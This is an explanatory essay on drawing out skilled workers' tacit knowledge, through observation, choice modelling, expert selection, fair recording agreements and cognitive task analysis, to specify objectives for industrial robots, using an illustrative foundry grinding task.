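# Eliciting Craft Experts' Tacit Knowledge to Specify Objectives for Industrial Robots

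## Tacit skill, robot objectives and the gap between them

Robots do much of the heavy and repetitive work in factories, such as moving large parts, stamping and spot welding. Skilled people still do much of the grinding, polishing, sealing and inspecting, partly because no two parts are quite alike and the worker has to adjust to each one. An engineer who wants a robot to take over such a job must specify what it should aim for, what it must never do, when the part is finished, and when to stop and fetch someone. The people who know these things best can seldom put all of them into words. Eliciting their tacit knowledge means watching and recording their work and offering them choices, as well as asking them questions, and then putting the results in a form a robot can use. This work draws on the philosophy and sociology of skill, human-factors research (the study of people at work with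 machines) and robot learning.

Suppose a foundry wants a robot to grind a cast metal fitting on an abrasive belt. The example and its numbers are illustrative. The drawing gives the dimensions, with a tolerance of ±0.3 mm, and a maximum surface roughness of 0.8 micrometres. The woman who has ground these fittings for twenty years meets these requirements, but she works by signs and habits that aren't on the drawing. She listens to the pitch of the belt, feels the drag of the casting, watches for the colour change that means the metal is getting hot, and eases off as she comes to a thin edge.

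A real workshop comes fairly close to this example. Sanchez-Salas, Goh and Case (2017), in *Identifying Variability Key Characteristics for Automation Design*, filmed and interviewed three operators who grind and polish cast components for a firm serving the aerospace and power industries. Only these three could handle the firm's most complex part, which takes about ten minutes and allows a deviation of 50 micrometres or less at most points. All three kept checking the part as they worked, mainly by sight and touch. Sound and colour are cues only for the illustrative grinder. As a wheel wore down, all three ground for longer and two also pressed harder. Pressing harder makes the machine vibrate, wears the wheel faster and can remove more metal than the operator intended. No single correct pressure can be written down, because the operators keep adjusting it to suit the wheel, the part and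 the time already spent.

### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called this sort of knowledge tacit. On his account, it is what a skilled person knows how to do or judge but cannot fully state. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to cycle or swim. It explains this by distinguishing focal awareness of what a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of what she relies on in order to attend to it. Someone groping in the dark with a stick at first feels it jerk against the palm, but with practice feels its tip touching things instead. In the same way, the grinder feels the belt biting into the casting and pays no attention to the pressure on her fingers, though she depends on it. If she turned her attention to her fingers, she would grind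 worse, and if someone asks her about them afterwards, she may have little to report.

Some laboratory evidence supports him. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. The task was very different from foundry work, but the experiment shows that questioning people and observing them can give different answers about what they know.

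What a skilled person relies on can sometimes be stated. Polanyi gives a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer towards the lean on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. A cyclist can't use this formula, but a controller with fast enough reactions might. Polanyi also accepted that motion studies can identify the separate acts that make up a skill, but he argued that a learner has the skill only after finding the knack of coordinating them. Instruments can now record many parts of a skill. Ng, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *A method for capturing the tacit knowledge in the surface finishing skill*, put sensors on a hand-held belt grinder to log contact force, tool path and feed rate, and used a laser scanner to record how the shape of the workpiece changed. Such a log contains information the operator could not have dictated, but it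 does not show which of the logged quantities she was responding to or what she was trying to achieve by doing so.

### Unsaid, bodily and shared knowledge

Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers situations that call for different remedies. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides them by why the knowledge stays unstated. He calls the shallowest kind relational. People could state this knowledge, but they are keeping it secret or do not realise what the other person needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balance on a bicycle, and Collins thinks science can in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what counts as acceptable, comes from belonging to a community. Collins sees no way to spell it out by small steps from current understanding, but he leaves open that somebody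 may find one.

Grinding at the foundry involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The customer paints over one face of the fitting, so scratches there do not matter. Everyone on the shift knows this but nobody has thought to tell the engineer, so this knowledge is relational. Knowing how to ease off at the thin edge is somatic. Knowing how even a ground surface has to look before inspectors and buyers accept it as good work is collective, and the roughness figure on the drawing captures only part of it. Collins insists that the three kinds usually occur together in any craft, and he objected when a reviewer used a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge alone. The engineer therefore needs more than one method. Good questions will bring out the painted face and force sensors may capture the easing off, but the standard of finish remains with the inspectors and buyers.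 A camera system trained on the inspectors' past verdicts might match them well for a time, but they and the buyers can still change the standard.

In *The Case for the Development of Novel Human Skills Capture Methodologies*, human-factors researchers Everitt and Fletcher (2015) compare tacit skill in manufacturing to a cellist's more than to a chess player's. They speculate that because factory tasks are stable and much repeated, operators rarely have to devise a strategy and mostly follow unofficial procedures learned through practice. They argue that anyone automating a task should capture these procedures, along with the visual judgement and feel that conventional task analysis leaves out. The grinding study only partly supports their speculation, since its operators did seem to follow stored rules, but those rules required continual adjustment.

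*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticises the scheme in Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* on philosophical grounds. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no one managed it from written sources alone. Some copies worked because their builders had reproduced a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. The paper objects that nobody involved knew anything about the lead, so the copying succeeded without knowledge of any kind. It also says Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of the task, because he counts cycling as less tacit once a robot could do it by formula, even though cyclists have learned nothing new. This second objection looks fair as philosophy, but it matters less to someone specifying a robot's job, who needs an account of the task regardless of what the grinder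 knows. The short lead should concern that person more, because good work can depend on something that no one has noticed and that no interview will bring up.

### The bread machine

The best-known claim that a company moved a craftsman's tacit knowledge into a machine comes from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's management book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). In the mid-1980s the Japanese firm Matsushita, now Panasonic, was developing a home bread-making machine, but the prototype made poor bread, and a master baker could not tell the team what was missing. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. After about a year of trials, the engineers had a machine that reproduced the motion, with ribs inside the dough case to hold the dough. Nonaka and Takeuchi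 took this as a case of tacit knowledge passing from one person to another and then becoming explicit.

The less contentious half of the claim is that an apprentice can learn what a master cannot say; the dispute is over what ended up in the machine. Polanyi had written, in a passage reproduced in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that the master does not explicitly know.

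Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing what people did in each case. They distinguished actions that people can carry out in the same way each time, which a machine can mimic, from actions that have to vary with the situation. They concluded that the machine mimics the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success depends on what other people contribute, and a master baker does not need those people. They call the breadmaker a "social prosthesis", a device that works because others have rearranged the world around it. Collins adds elsewhere that machines can do much of a baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, which he classes as collective knowledge.

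In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, the management scholar Stephen Gourlay reaches a similar view through a different argument. He points out that Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem sometimes as taste and sometimes as kneading. If it was taste, he argues, the twist may have had nothing to do with the solution, because taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and baking. He bases this on a single source from 1947, and it is probably the weakest step in his case. His stronger point is that Nonaka and Takeuchi do not report what the long series of prototype trials contributed. In his reading, the designers changed the problem into one that a machine could handle, much as inventors built working aircraft only after they stopped copying birds.

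None of these critics denies that the machine makes bread, or that watching the baker may have helped. A plant that wants good fittings can reasonably get them by changing the problem, even if the robot then grinds differently from a person. The critics' argument matters for keeping track of the judgements a hand grinder makes. She chooses and changes her own belts, notices a bad casting before she starts and decides when a part is good enough. Once a robot does the grinding, somebody must either write those judgements into its instructions or assign them to a named person, and a plant that believes it has "captured" the skill may do neither.

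### What an objective contains

An objective is everything that defines good work for the robot. It has five parts, shown here with examples for the fitting.

| Part | Purpose | Entry for the fitting (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Measurable quantities to which the other parts refer | Minutes on the belt, metal lost at the thin edge, contact force, roughness |
| Cost function | Ranks the permitted ways of doing the job | 0.5 per minute, plus 1 per tenth of a millimetre lost at the edge |
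| Hard limits | Bounds the robot may not cross, whatever it would gain | Contact force never above 40 newtons |
| Acceptance tests | Pass or fail on the finished part | Dimensions within ±0.3 mm, roughness at most 0.8 micrometres |
| Rules for stopping or asking | Hand the decision to a person | Stop if the belt tears, ask if a cavity opens in the casting |

The cost function is usually a weighted sum, J = w·Φ, where Φ is the list of feature totals for the whole job and w is a list of weights. The dot means that each total is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. A lower J means better work. (Much of the literature uses a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Suppose the robot can grind the fitting in two ways, and the weights are 0.5 per minute and 1 per tenth of a millimetre removed at the edge. The careful pass takes 3 minutes and removes 0.05 mm, so its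 cost is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. The quick pass takes 2 minutes and removes 0.2 mm, so its cost is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 3. Both leave a part that passes the acceptance tests, so only the cost function shows that the careful pass is better.

The weights set how much of one quantity the robot will trade for another. With these numbers, a tenth of a millimetre lost at the edge counts the same as two minutes of belt time, however many times the robot makes that trade. Anything that nobody wants traded needs a hard limit instead. A weighted sum also treats the second tenth of a millimetre as no worse than the first. The grinder may well disagree, in which case the engineer can add a feature that grows faster than the loss itself.

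A policy, unlike an objective, is the rule, programmed or learned, by which the robot turns what it senses into action, such as pressing with 20 newtons and dropping to 8 near an edge. The operators whom Sanchez-Salas and colleagues studied each worked in a slightly different way. Inspectors could tell from the marks on a part who had finished it, yet the parts were equally acceptable, so several policies met the same standard. If a robot copied the pressure one operator used on a fresh wheel, its policy would fail as the wheel wore. An objective stated in terms of the finished surface would still rank the results correctly, and the robot could use it to look for a pressure that works.

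That is the reason to infer what people are aiming at as well as imitate what they do. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves, for the standard mathematical model of such tasks, that several different rewards can fit even unlimited feedback from a single environment equally well. Recordings of a grinder working only on thick castings reveal nothing about thin edges, however long the recordings are.

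A specification gap is a difference between the objective given to the robot and what the expert and the plant require. If the engineer leaves edge loss out of the cost function above, the careful pass scores 1.5 and the quick pass 1, so the quick pass now ranks first. Other gaps come from a badly set weight, a limit nobody wrote down, or a missing rule for when the robot should ask. The objective can also contain too much. If the engineer writes one operator's personal habits into it as requirements, the robot spends time on marks that no customer asked for. Specification gaps are separate from control problems, which may make a robot fail even at a sound objective. A very capable robot will carry out a defective objective exactly, causing danger or waste.

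### Reading an expert's choices

If the grinder cannot state her weights, the engineer can try to infer them from what she chooses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model of choice covers most of the ways in which people give robots information about their aims. Even a reward that somebody writes down by hand counts, in their scheme, as evidence about the intended reward and may differ from it. In terms of cost, the model is:

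P(option) is proportional to exp(−βJ)

The probability that the expert picks an option with cost J is exp(−βJ) divided by the sum of exp(−βJ) over all the options open to her. The parameter β, which is zero or more, measures how consistently she picks the lower-cost option. Suppose the careful pass has a cost of 2 and the quick pass a cost of 3. With β = 1, exp(−2) is 0.135 and exp(−3) is 0.050, so she picks the careful pass with probability 0.135/0.185, or 73% of the time. With β = 0 she picks it half the time, and with β = 3 she picks it 95% of the time. Only the difference in cost matters, so costs of 12 and 13 would give the same percentages. As β grows without limit, the model becomes a strict rule that the chosen option costs no more than any alternative.

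Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, and by assuming as little else as possible. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

Each kind of evidence fits the model once the engineer says what the options were:

- In a demonstration, the expert chooses one way of doing the job out of all the ways she could have done it.
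- In a correction, she chooses one change to the robot's motion out of all the changes she could have made, including none.
- In a pairwise comparison, she chooses one of the two results or motions in front of her.

Even switching the robot off counts as a choice between having it stand still from that point on and letting it continue with what it was about to do.

The engineer can then use the model to infer the grinder's objective from her choices. Suppose the engineer considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the grinder weighs edge loss as in the table, or that she cares only about time, still weighted at 0.5 per minute. She picks the careful pass. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 38% under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 66%. If she makes the same choice again, independently, it rises to 79%. At β = 0,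 both hypotheses give each option a probability of 50%, so the engineer learns nothing from her choice. The model is attractive for tacit knowledge because the grinder never has to mention the edge.

The model needs a correct list of options and the right features. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, as in a demonstration, the robot may assume the wrong ones and learn the wrong lesson. If the grinder's belt runs at only one speed, a learner that assumes she chose that speed will infer a preference she does not have. If the engineer had listed only minutes on the belt as a feature, the model could treat the grinder's choice of the three-minute pass only as a mistake or a preference for slow work.

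## Choosing the experts and agreeing terms with them

What an engineer infers from demonstrations and choices depends on which experts provide them. Choosing experts by their results is safer than choosing by seniority, which is easier, because someone can repeat a bad habit for twenty years. The foundry could give each candidate a similar batch of castings, including some awkward ones, and have the finished parts measured by someone who doesn't know who ground which. It should also compare the time each candidate took and the number of parts scrapped or reground.

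### Finding out who is skilled

Researchers have tried to measure welding skill from hand movements. In *Identifying welding skills for robot assistance*, van Essen, van der Jagt and colleagues (2008) used motion capture, which tracks markers in three dimensions, to work out the path of the torch tip. Skilled welders controlled the tip's sideways movement, height above the metal and speed along the seam better than unskilled welders did, and their movements contained fewer and smaller vibrations.

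*Identifying welding skills for training and assistance with robot* (Erden and Tomiyama, 2009) assesses skill with six criteria: how much the tip's position varies in each of three directions, and how much its speed varies in each. Every criterion has a threshold, and the further a welder exceeds it, the higher the alarm level. The alarm levels combine into a degree of skill for that performance. Variation in position along the seam and variation in height best separated skilled from unskilled work. The researchers started with performances they had already classed as skilled or unskilled, so the criteria depend on that classification being right.

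A later experiment shows how such a measure can go wrong. In *End-point Impedance Measurements at Human Hand during Interactive Manual Welding with Robot*, Erden and Billard (2014) recruited five professional welders from their university's workshops and six researchers who had welded once or twice at most. Everyone welded thin steel plates by hand-guiding a torch mounted on a robot arm. Two of the professionals could not adapt, because welders usually rest their welding arm on the table to steady it, and doing so made the robot shake. The other three professionals were steadier on average than the novices (a variation of 0.96 mm against 1.26 mm), but one novice was steadier than two of them. An engineer who picked teachers by steadiness on this robot would have rejected two professional welders and ranked a novice above two more. Steadiness may help explain how good welders get their results,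 but engineers should choose experts by the quality of their welds.

Aptitude tests are no substitute for a trial on real work, at least in inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See et al., 2017) reports seven studies of X-ray baggage screening with more than 1,000 American airport security officers. The researchers tested the officers' visual search, spatial reasoning, general intelligence and eyesight, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variance in their screening accuracy.

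### Measuring agreement

Experts who do well on a trial may still disagree about what counts as good. Suppose two of the foundry's inspectors judge the same 100 fittings. They both accept 70, both reject 10, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts, so they agree on 80% of the fittings. But each inspector accepts 80 of the 100. Two people accepting fittings at random at that rate would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

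Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. In *Cohen's Kappa*, Harkins (2026) works through an example with 35 samples that has 74.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.356, which he considers unacceptable in most settings. He suggests clearer standards, better lighting, training, and boundary samples, which are reference parts that show the limit of acceptable work. The same formula can measure an inspector's agreement with a reference verdict, or with her own earlier verdicts if she unknowingly judges the same parts twice.

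Kappa is hard to interpret when almost every part is good. If two inspectors judge 100 fittings, both accept the same 90, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is about −0.05, because they never reject the same fitting. The engineer should include plenty of bad and borderline parts in the test and report the raw counts along with kappa.

Agreement also doesn't show who is right. *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022) describes a test in which 50 people from the industry judged photographs of 26 engine blades, each shown twice in random order. On average, they gave the same verdict both times for 82.5% of the blades, and the correct verdict both times for 67.7%. All 50 agreed on only four blades, partly because larger groups agree less often. When there were only two inspectors, they agreed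 on 65.4%.

The individual results are more useful for choosing an expert. One inspector was perfectly consistent and missed no defective blade, but wrongly rejected 12 of the 18 sound ones. Another gave the same verdict twice on 25 of the 26 blades and scored slightly above average for accuracy, yet passed seven of the eight defective blades both times. Someone choosing a teacher by consistency, or even by overall accuracy, could have picked this second inspector. The inspectors saw only photographs, so they may do better when they can handle the blades.

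### How often inspectors are wrong

Writers on inspection often quote an error rate of 20 to 30%, which comes from a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox. See and colleagues repeat it, and so does *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing* (Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019), which adds that unclear standards push inspectors towards personal criteria that can drift. The figure is weak evidence about present-day plants, and it combines two different kinds of mistake.

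In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See had 82 inspectors look for eight types of defect in 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80% that she cites, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. Using the inspectors' confidence ratings to choose which parts to reinspect was not an efficient way to improve accuracy.

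These errors become part of the robot's objective if the foundry uses its inspectors' verdicts as the acceptance test. Inspectors like See's would send about a third of the sound fittings back to the robot for more grinding, and each extra pass would remove metal from an already finished part. Before using the verdicts to train a robot, the foundry should check a sample of them against measurements or against how the parts perform in service.

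### When good experts differ

Experts can disagree about the standard or about the technique. If one inspector accepts a faint scratch and another rejects it, the plant and its customer, not the engineer, have to decide whether it is acceptable. They can then record the decision as a boundary sample. If two grinders meet the same standard in different ways, the engineer can average their techniques, choose one or keep both.

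Averaging works for repeated estimates of one quantity, such as the depth of a scratch, because independent errors partly cancel. But averaging two experts' techniques can produce one that fails, because the parts of a technique depend on each other. Suppose the metal removed is proportional to force multiplied by time, and the fitting needs 60 newton-minutes. One grinder presses with 10 newtons for 6 minutes and the other with 30 newtons for 2 minutes, so both remove the right amount. Their average, 20 newtons for 4 minutes, comes to 80 newton-minutes and removes a third too much. Similarly, if one grinder goes round a raised boss on the left and the other on the right, the average path runs into the boss.

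Choosing one expert avoids these blends and gives the robot a consistent example, but the robot will also copy that person's quirks, like the telltale marks in Sanchez-Salas and colleagues' study. Keeping the styles apart requires labelling every recording with the expert's name, collecting enough recordings of each style, and having the robot follow one style from start to finish. It also lets the engineer check whether both styles score well under the same cost function. If one scores badly, the cost function may be missing something. Some variation will remain within one person, including reversed choices between the same two motions, which the choice model represents with a lower β.

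For the foundry, the sensible start is to record its two or three best grinders separately and average nothing except measurements.

### Skill on tape

Engineers were recording machinists' skill on tape in the 1940s, and the argument over why industry dropped the method is relevant to any plant that wants its workers to teach a machine. The historian David Noble describes the method, called record-playback, in *Forces of Production* (1984). A machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's motions, and the machine made further parts by playing back the tape. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated such a system at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. It reproduced motions to within a thousandth of an inch. Peaslee noted that the tape even kept adjustments the machinist made without thinking, such as those for tool wear. Noble adds that the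 enthusiasts underestimated changes between runs, including changes in the tool, the material and the temperature.

General Electric had just been through a bitter strike, which the union won in 1946. Holmes recalled that the engineers "didn't go tell the union about the project." They did all the machining for the recordings themselves, although the company's machinists were among the most skilled in the world.

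With the rival method, numerical control, a programmer worked from the drawing and wrote out every movement as instructions for the machine, so no one had to demonstrate the job. Noble argues that managers preferred it chiefly because it took decisions about speed and output away from the machinist. He reports one machinery engineer's complaint about record-playback: "Do what I say, not what I do." In Britain in 1968, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress found that machinists kept control of automatic machines, and kept their old pay scale, only where they still programmed the machines by hand or by recording.

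Noble's own evidence includes other reasons for the failure. Positioning errors entered twice, once in recording and once in playback. A recording could reproduce only what a machinist could do, while the Air Force was beginning to want machining on five axes at once. General Electric also sold its controls to machine builders, so the small workshops that might have wanted the system hardly heard of it. Engineers gave some of the testimony about motives thirty years later. Control was clearly one reason, but it is harder to show that it was the decisive one.

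Critics objected more to the conclusions Noble drew from the history. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die firm, wrote to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, without the book in front of him. He argued that most numerically controlled machines were in small workshops where an experienced machinist controlled the programming as well as the cutting. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with survey figures showing that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the machines. But Fallows was also unpersuaded that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley studied American plants of various sizes and found that white-collar and blue-collar staff shared control. These objections count against any claim that numerical control had to take programming away from machinists, but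 they do not explain why General Electric abandoned record-playback.

### Who teaches robots now

Record-playback survived in robotics, where Noble says it remained the dominant method until shortly before he wrote. People still teach robots by showing them what to do, but the teacher is often not a master of the craft.

Teaching robots has become an occupation in China. People's Daily Online's *手取り足取りでロボットに「仕事」を教える体験とは？* (2026) describes Wei Xingfeng, a robot development and application engineer at a factory in Zhejiang province who used to work on conventional robot arms. He remotely operates a humanoid robot as it picks up an aluminium plate, turns it and puts it in a box. He says the robot gradually begins to manage an action by itself after 700 repetitions and ten hours of usable data. His pay has risen since he changed jobs. Knowing robots is probably enough for moving plates, but if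 Wei demonstrated belt grinding, the robot would learn his technique instead of an expert grinder's.

In India, companies collect recordings from ordinary workers. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers wear cameras on the job and that AI companies buy the footage. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a woman who films herself slicing mangoes at home, with a smartphone strapped to her head, for just over two dollars per hour of video. Paying by the hour of video rewards length regardless of the quality of the work. Such footage may teach a robot how hands generally move, but it can't supply an objective for the fitting, because a head camera doesn't measure contact force and nobody has checked whether the wearer is good at the job.

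### Terms for honest answers

A grinding expert decides how much the robot can learn from her. She can leave out a technique she uses on thin edges, work slowly while the sensors are running, or follow a written procedure that she normally ignores. The engineer may never notice, and better sensors cannot record a technique she chooses not to use.

Workers have long had reasons to limit their output. Bethlehem Steel complained to General Electric that the men grinding its steel rolls would finish only a set number a day, "say, only eight", whatever the managers wanted. If an engineer had recorded those men, a robot could have learned their quota as though it were the right speed for the job. Only the men could have said whether the limit protected their pay, their backs or the quality of the rolls.

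Deceiving people about why they are being recorded gives them more reason to work differently on camera. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that staff at a garment factory outside Delhi told tailors their head cameras would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected that the real purpose was AI, so they opened the cameras and found recordings of their hands and of everything they had said. According to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, a Guardian investigation found that factories received money for taking part, while many workers did not fully know how companies would use the footage or that it could be sold. None of this reporting measures whether people did work differently on camera.

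A foundry that wants to record a grinder's work should agree terms with her before recording starts. It should tell her what the sensors and cameras record, what the recordings are for and who will receive them, and let her refuse or stop without penalty. It should also promise not to use the recordings for discipline or to set piece rates, because otherwise she has good reason to work differently while being recorded. It should pay her for the time she spends explaining and repeating work, at no less than she would have earned by grinding.

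The foundry and the grinder also need to agree in writing on who owns the recordings. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) treats who owns the training data workers produce as an open question, and the Human Rights Research Center sees gaps in India's privacy law. A contract can state whether the foundry may sell the recordings or use them at another plant, and what the grinder receives if it does.

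Fear of replacement is the hardest of these to deal with because it may be justified. If the foundry plans to keep the expert on to judge borderline castings and correct the robot, it can put that job and its pay in writing. If it plans to cut her job, it should tell her before the recording starts and offer her enough to make teaching the robot worthwhile, though she may still refuse.

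## Interviewing and observing experts at work

Once a grinder has agreed to teach, the engineer has to find out what the grinder does and what guides her. Human-factors researchers do this with cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews and observation to bring out the cues, decisions and goals behind visible work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) cites a review covering more than 100 methods, but the foundry needs only a few. The engineer watches the work, breaks it into steps, records what guides each step, asks about difficult past jobs, and has the grinders check the result.

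### Watching the work and breaking it into steps

The engineer should start by reading the drawings, work instructions and scrap records, to avoid using the grinder's time on things anyone could look up. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives the example of a study of experts who interpret aerial photographs. The interviewer learned the basic vocabulary first, because it would have made no sense to ask such an expert what limestone is.

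Documents leave out a good deal, though. A weather forecaster told researchers that she predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that such a rule would hardly appear in an official procedure. Yet it already includes the measurable quantity and the threshold that a robot needs.

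The next step is to watch the experts work. In *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021) shadowed inspectors at a Canadian plant that overhauls aircraft engines. Without interacting with the inspectors, they noted where they looked, how they turned a part under the light and whom they talked to. Afterwards they asked the inspectors to think aloud while working. In *Feasibility of capturing crafts-based knowledge in an AI System*, Walker (2019) reports using the think-aloud technique with three machinists polishing a glass part. Each wore a camera and a lapel microphone, and the researchers turned the recordings into flow charts of the steps.

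Thinking aloud suits polishing on a computer-controlled machine better than grinding by hand. The belt is loud, and talking could distract the grinder just as she reaches the thin edge. The engineer can film her instead and have her comment on the film soon afterwards. Cabour and colleagues also used this technique, calling it a self-confrontation interview.

The engineer then writes the job down as a hierarchical task analysis. This divides the overall goal into sub-goals, and the sub-goals into operations, with plans that give the order. An illustrative version for the fitting might look like this:

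- 0 Grind the fitting to the drawing. Plan: do 1 to 4 in order, and return to 3 if more grinding would cure a fault found at 4.
  - 1 Check the casting for cracks and cavities.
  - 2 Choose a belt and fit it.
  - 3 Grind. Plan: do 3.1, then 3.2, and do 3.3 throughout.
    - 3.1 Take the casting seam off the thick faces.
    - 3.2 Blend the thin edge.
    - 3.3 Watch for heat.
  - 4 Check the part and decide whether it is finished.

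An analyst could keep dividing a task into smaller steps indefinitely. In *Automating Human Skills*, Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker (2013) stopped when the steps were clear to both the analyst and the expert. That is enough detail for a training manual, but it may not be enough to specify a robot's objectives, because two people can agree on what "blend the thin edge" means without either knowing how much force to apply.

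Some steps are also harder to list than others. Everitt, Fletcher and Caird-Daley (2015), in *Task analysis of discrete and continuous skills*, propose one method for discrete tasks and another for continuous ones. Fitting a belt is a discrete task, a series of separate actions that an analyst can write down in order and classify as physical, perceptual or cognitive. Blending the edge is continuous because the grinder adjusts all the time, and much of her skill lies in knowing which cue to follow. A chronological list of that step would have only one entry, "ease off", which would not help the engineer.

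### What guides each step

Task decomposition fills in what the list of steps leaves out. For each step, the analyst records its purpose, the cue the worker relies on, the decision she makes, the likely error, any critical value, and how the step varies between people or parts.

Caird-Daley and colleagues, at Cranfield University in England, tried this on TIG welding, in which the welder holds a torch in one hand, feeds in a metal rod with the other and controls the current with a foot pedal. They worked with two welders, each with at least ten years' experience, in four sessions of two and a half to four and a half hours. The table shows one of their entries next to an illustrative entry for the thin edge.

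| Category | Torch height in TIG welding (Caird-Daley and colleagues) | Thin edge of the fitting (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the electrode at the best height above the molten pool | Remove the seam without thinning the edge |
| Cue | A faint hiss | The belt's pitch rises and the drag lessens |
| Decision | Is the electrode too high? | Is the edge about to take the full pressure? |
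| Action | Move the electrode back towards the metal | Ease off |
| Likely error | Too high, so the heat falls | Pressing on, so the edge rounds over |
| Critical value | 2 mm above the metal | None she can state |
| Variation | Differs with the metal and its thickness | A colleague tilts the part instead of easing off |

The hiss is easy to specify because the analysis has a critical value for it. The same welders judged how fast to move the torch partly by how tacky the molten pool felt when they dipped the rod into it, and the analysis has no critical value for that cue. It does list what happens when the speed is wrong. If the torch moves too slowly, heat builds up and burns a hole, and if it moves too fast, the weld does not go deep enough. An engineer could use those two failures to find the range by experiment, even though neither welder could say how tacky is too tacky. The welders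 could correct a problem by changing either the torch's speed or the current, and they differed in such choices.

Each welder also taught a novice while the researchers took notes. Caird-Daley and colleagues found this useful because the welders had to become more aware of what they did in order to explain it. Teaching also drew out tacit knowledge in Sheffield, where an experienced knifemaker took four one-day lessons from a veteran blade grinder while a designer filmed them. When the knifemaker asked how he knew that the blade was meeting the stone at the right angle, he could only say that he felt it. After watching her try, he showed her a small rocking movement of the hand that let her feel the front and back of the blade against the stone and settle between them. A robot with a force sensor might be able to find the angle with the same movement.

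A learner can't help draw out an expert's knowledge if the expert hides the work from her. A second Sheffield craftsman, who taught the same woman to make folding knives, sent her back to her own work while he repaired a mistake, then hid the repair from the camera. Walker's machinists were also possessive of their knowledge, and the researchers had to cut the workshop's special tooling out of the video. Manuals are unlikely to cover repairs and special tools, so a plant whose interviews omit them misses some of the knowledge it most needed. The foundry's agreement with its grinders should cover both.

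### Asking about difficult jobs

An engineer who watches for a week may see only ordinary castings. The critical decision method covers the unusual ones by having the expert go back over one difficult job in detail. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the method as an extension of an older technique for interviewing people about critical incidents.

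The expert first tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer then builds a timeline. According to *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the timeline should include what the expert noticed and thought as well as what physically happened. The expert corrects the timeline, and the interviewer picks the important moments and asks about each. According to Militello, the whole interview takes up to two hours.

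Hoffman's handbook prints ready-made questions for this kind of interview. Adapted to the fitting and extended a little, they might run:

- Tell me about the last fitting that gave you trouble. What were you trying to do?
- What did you see, hear or feel just before you eased off?
- What else could you have done at that point?
- Where would someone in their first year have gone wrong?
- Has the gauge ever passed a part that you thought was bad?
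- Have you ever picked up a casting and known straight away that something was wrong with it? What gave it away?
- What would have made you stop and fetch someone?

In a hypothetical interview of this kind, the grinder recalls a fitting that she abandoned halfway through. At first she says only that the belt was worn, so she changed it. When she goes through the timeline with the engineer, she adds that the metal began to colour after one minute instead of the usual two, although the seam was hardly coming off. She took that to mean the belt had glazed, or worn smooth, so that it rubbed instead of cutting. She says a beginner would have pressed harder and burned the edge. From her account, the engineer derives a rule to stop grinding when the metal heats up but the seam is hardly coming off. Observing an ordinary shift would not have revealed this rule.

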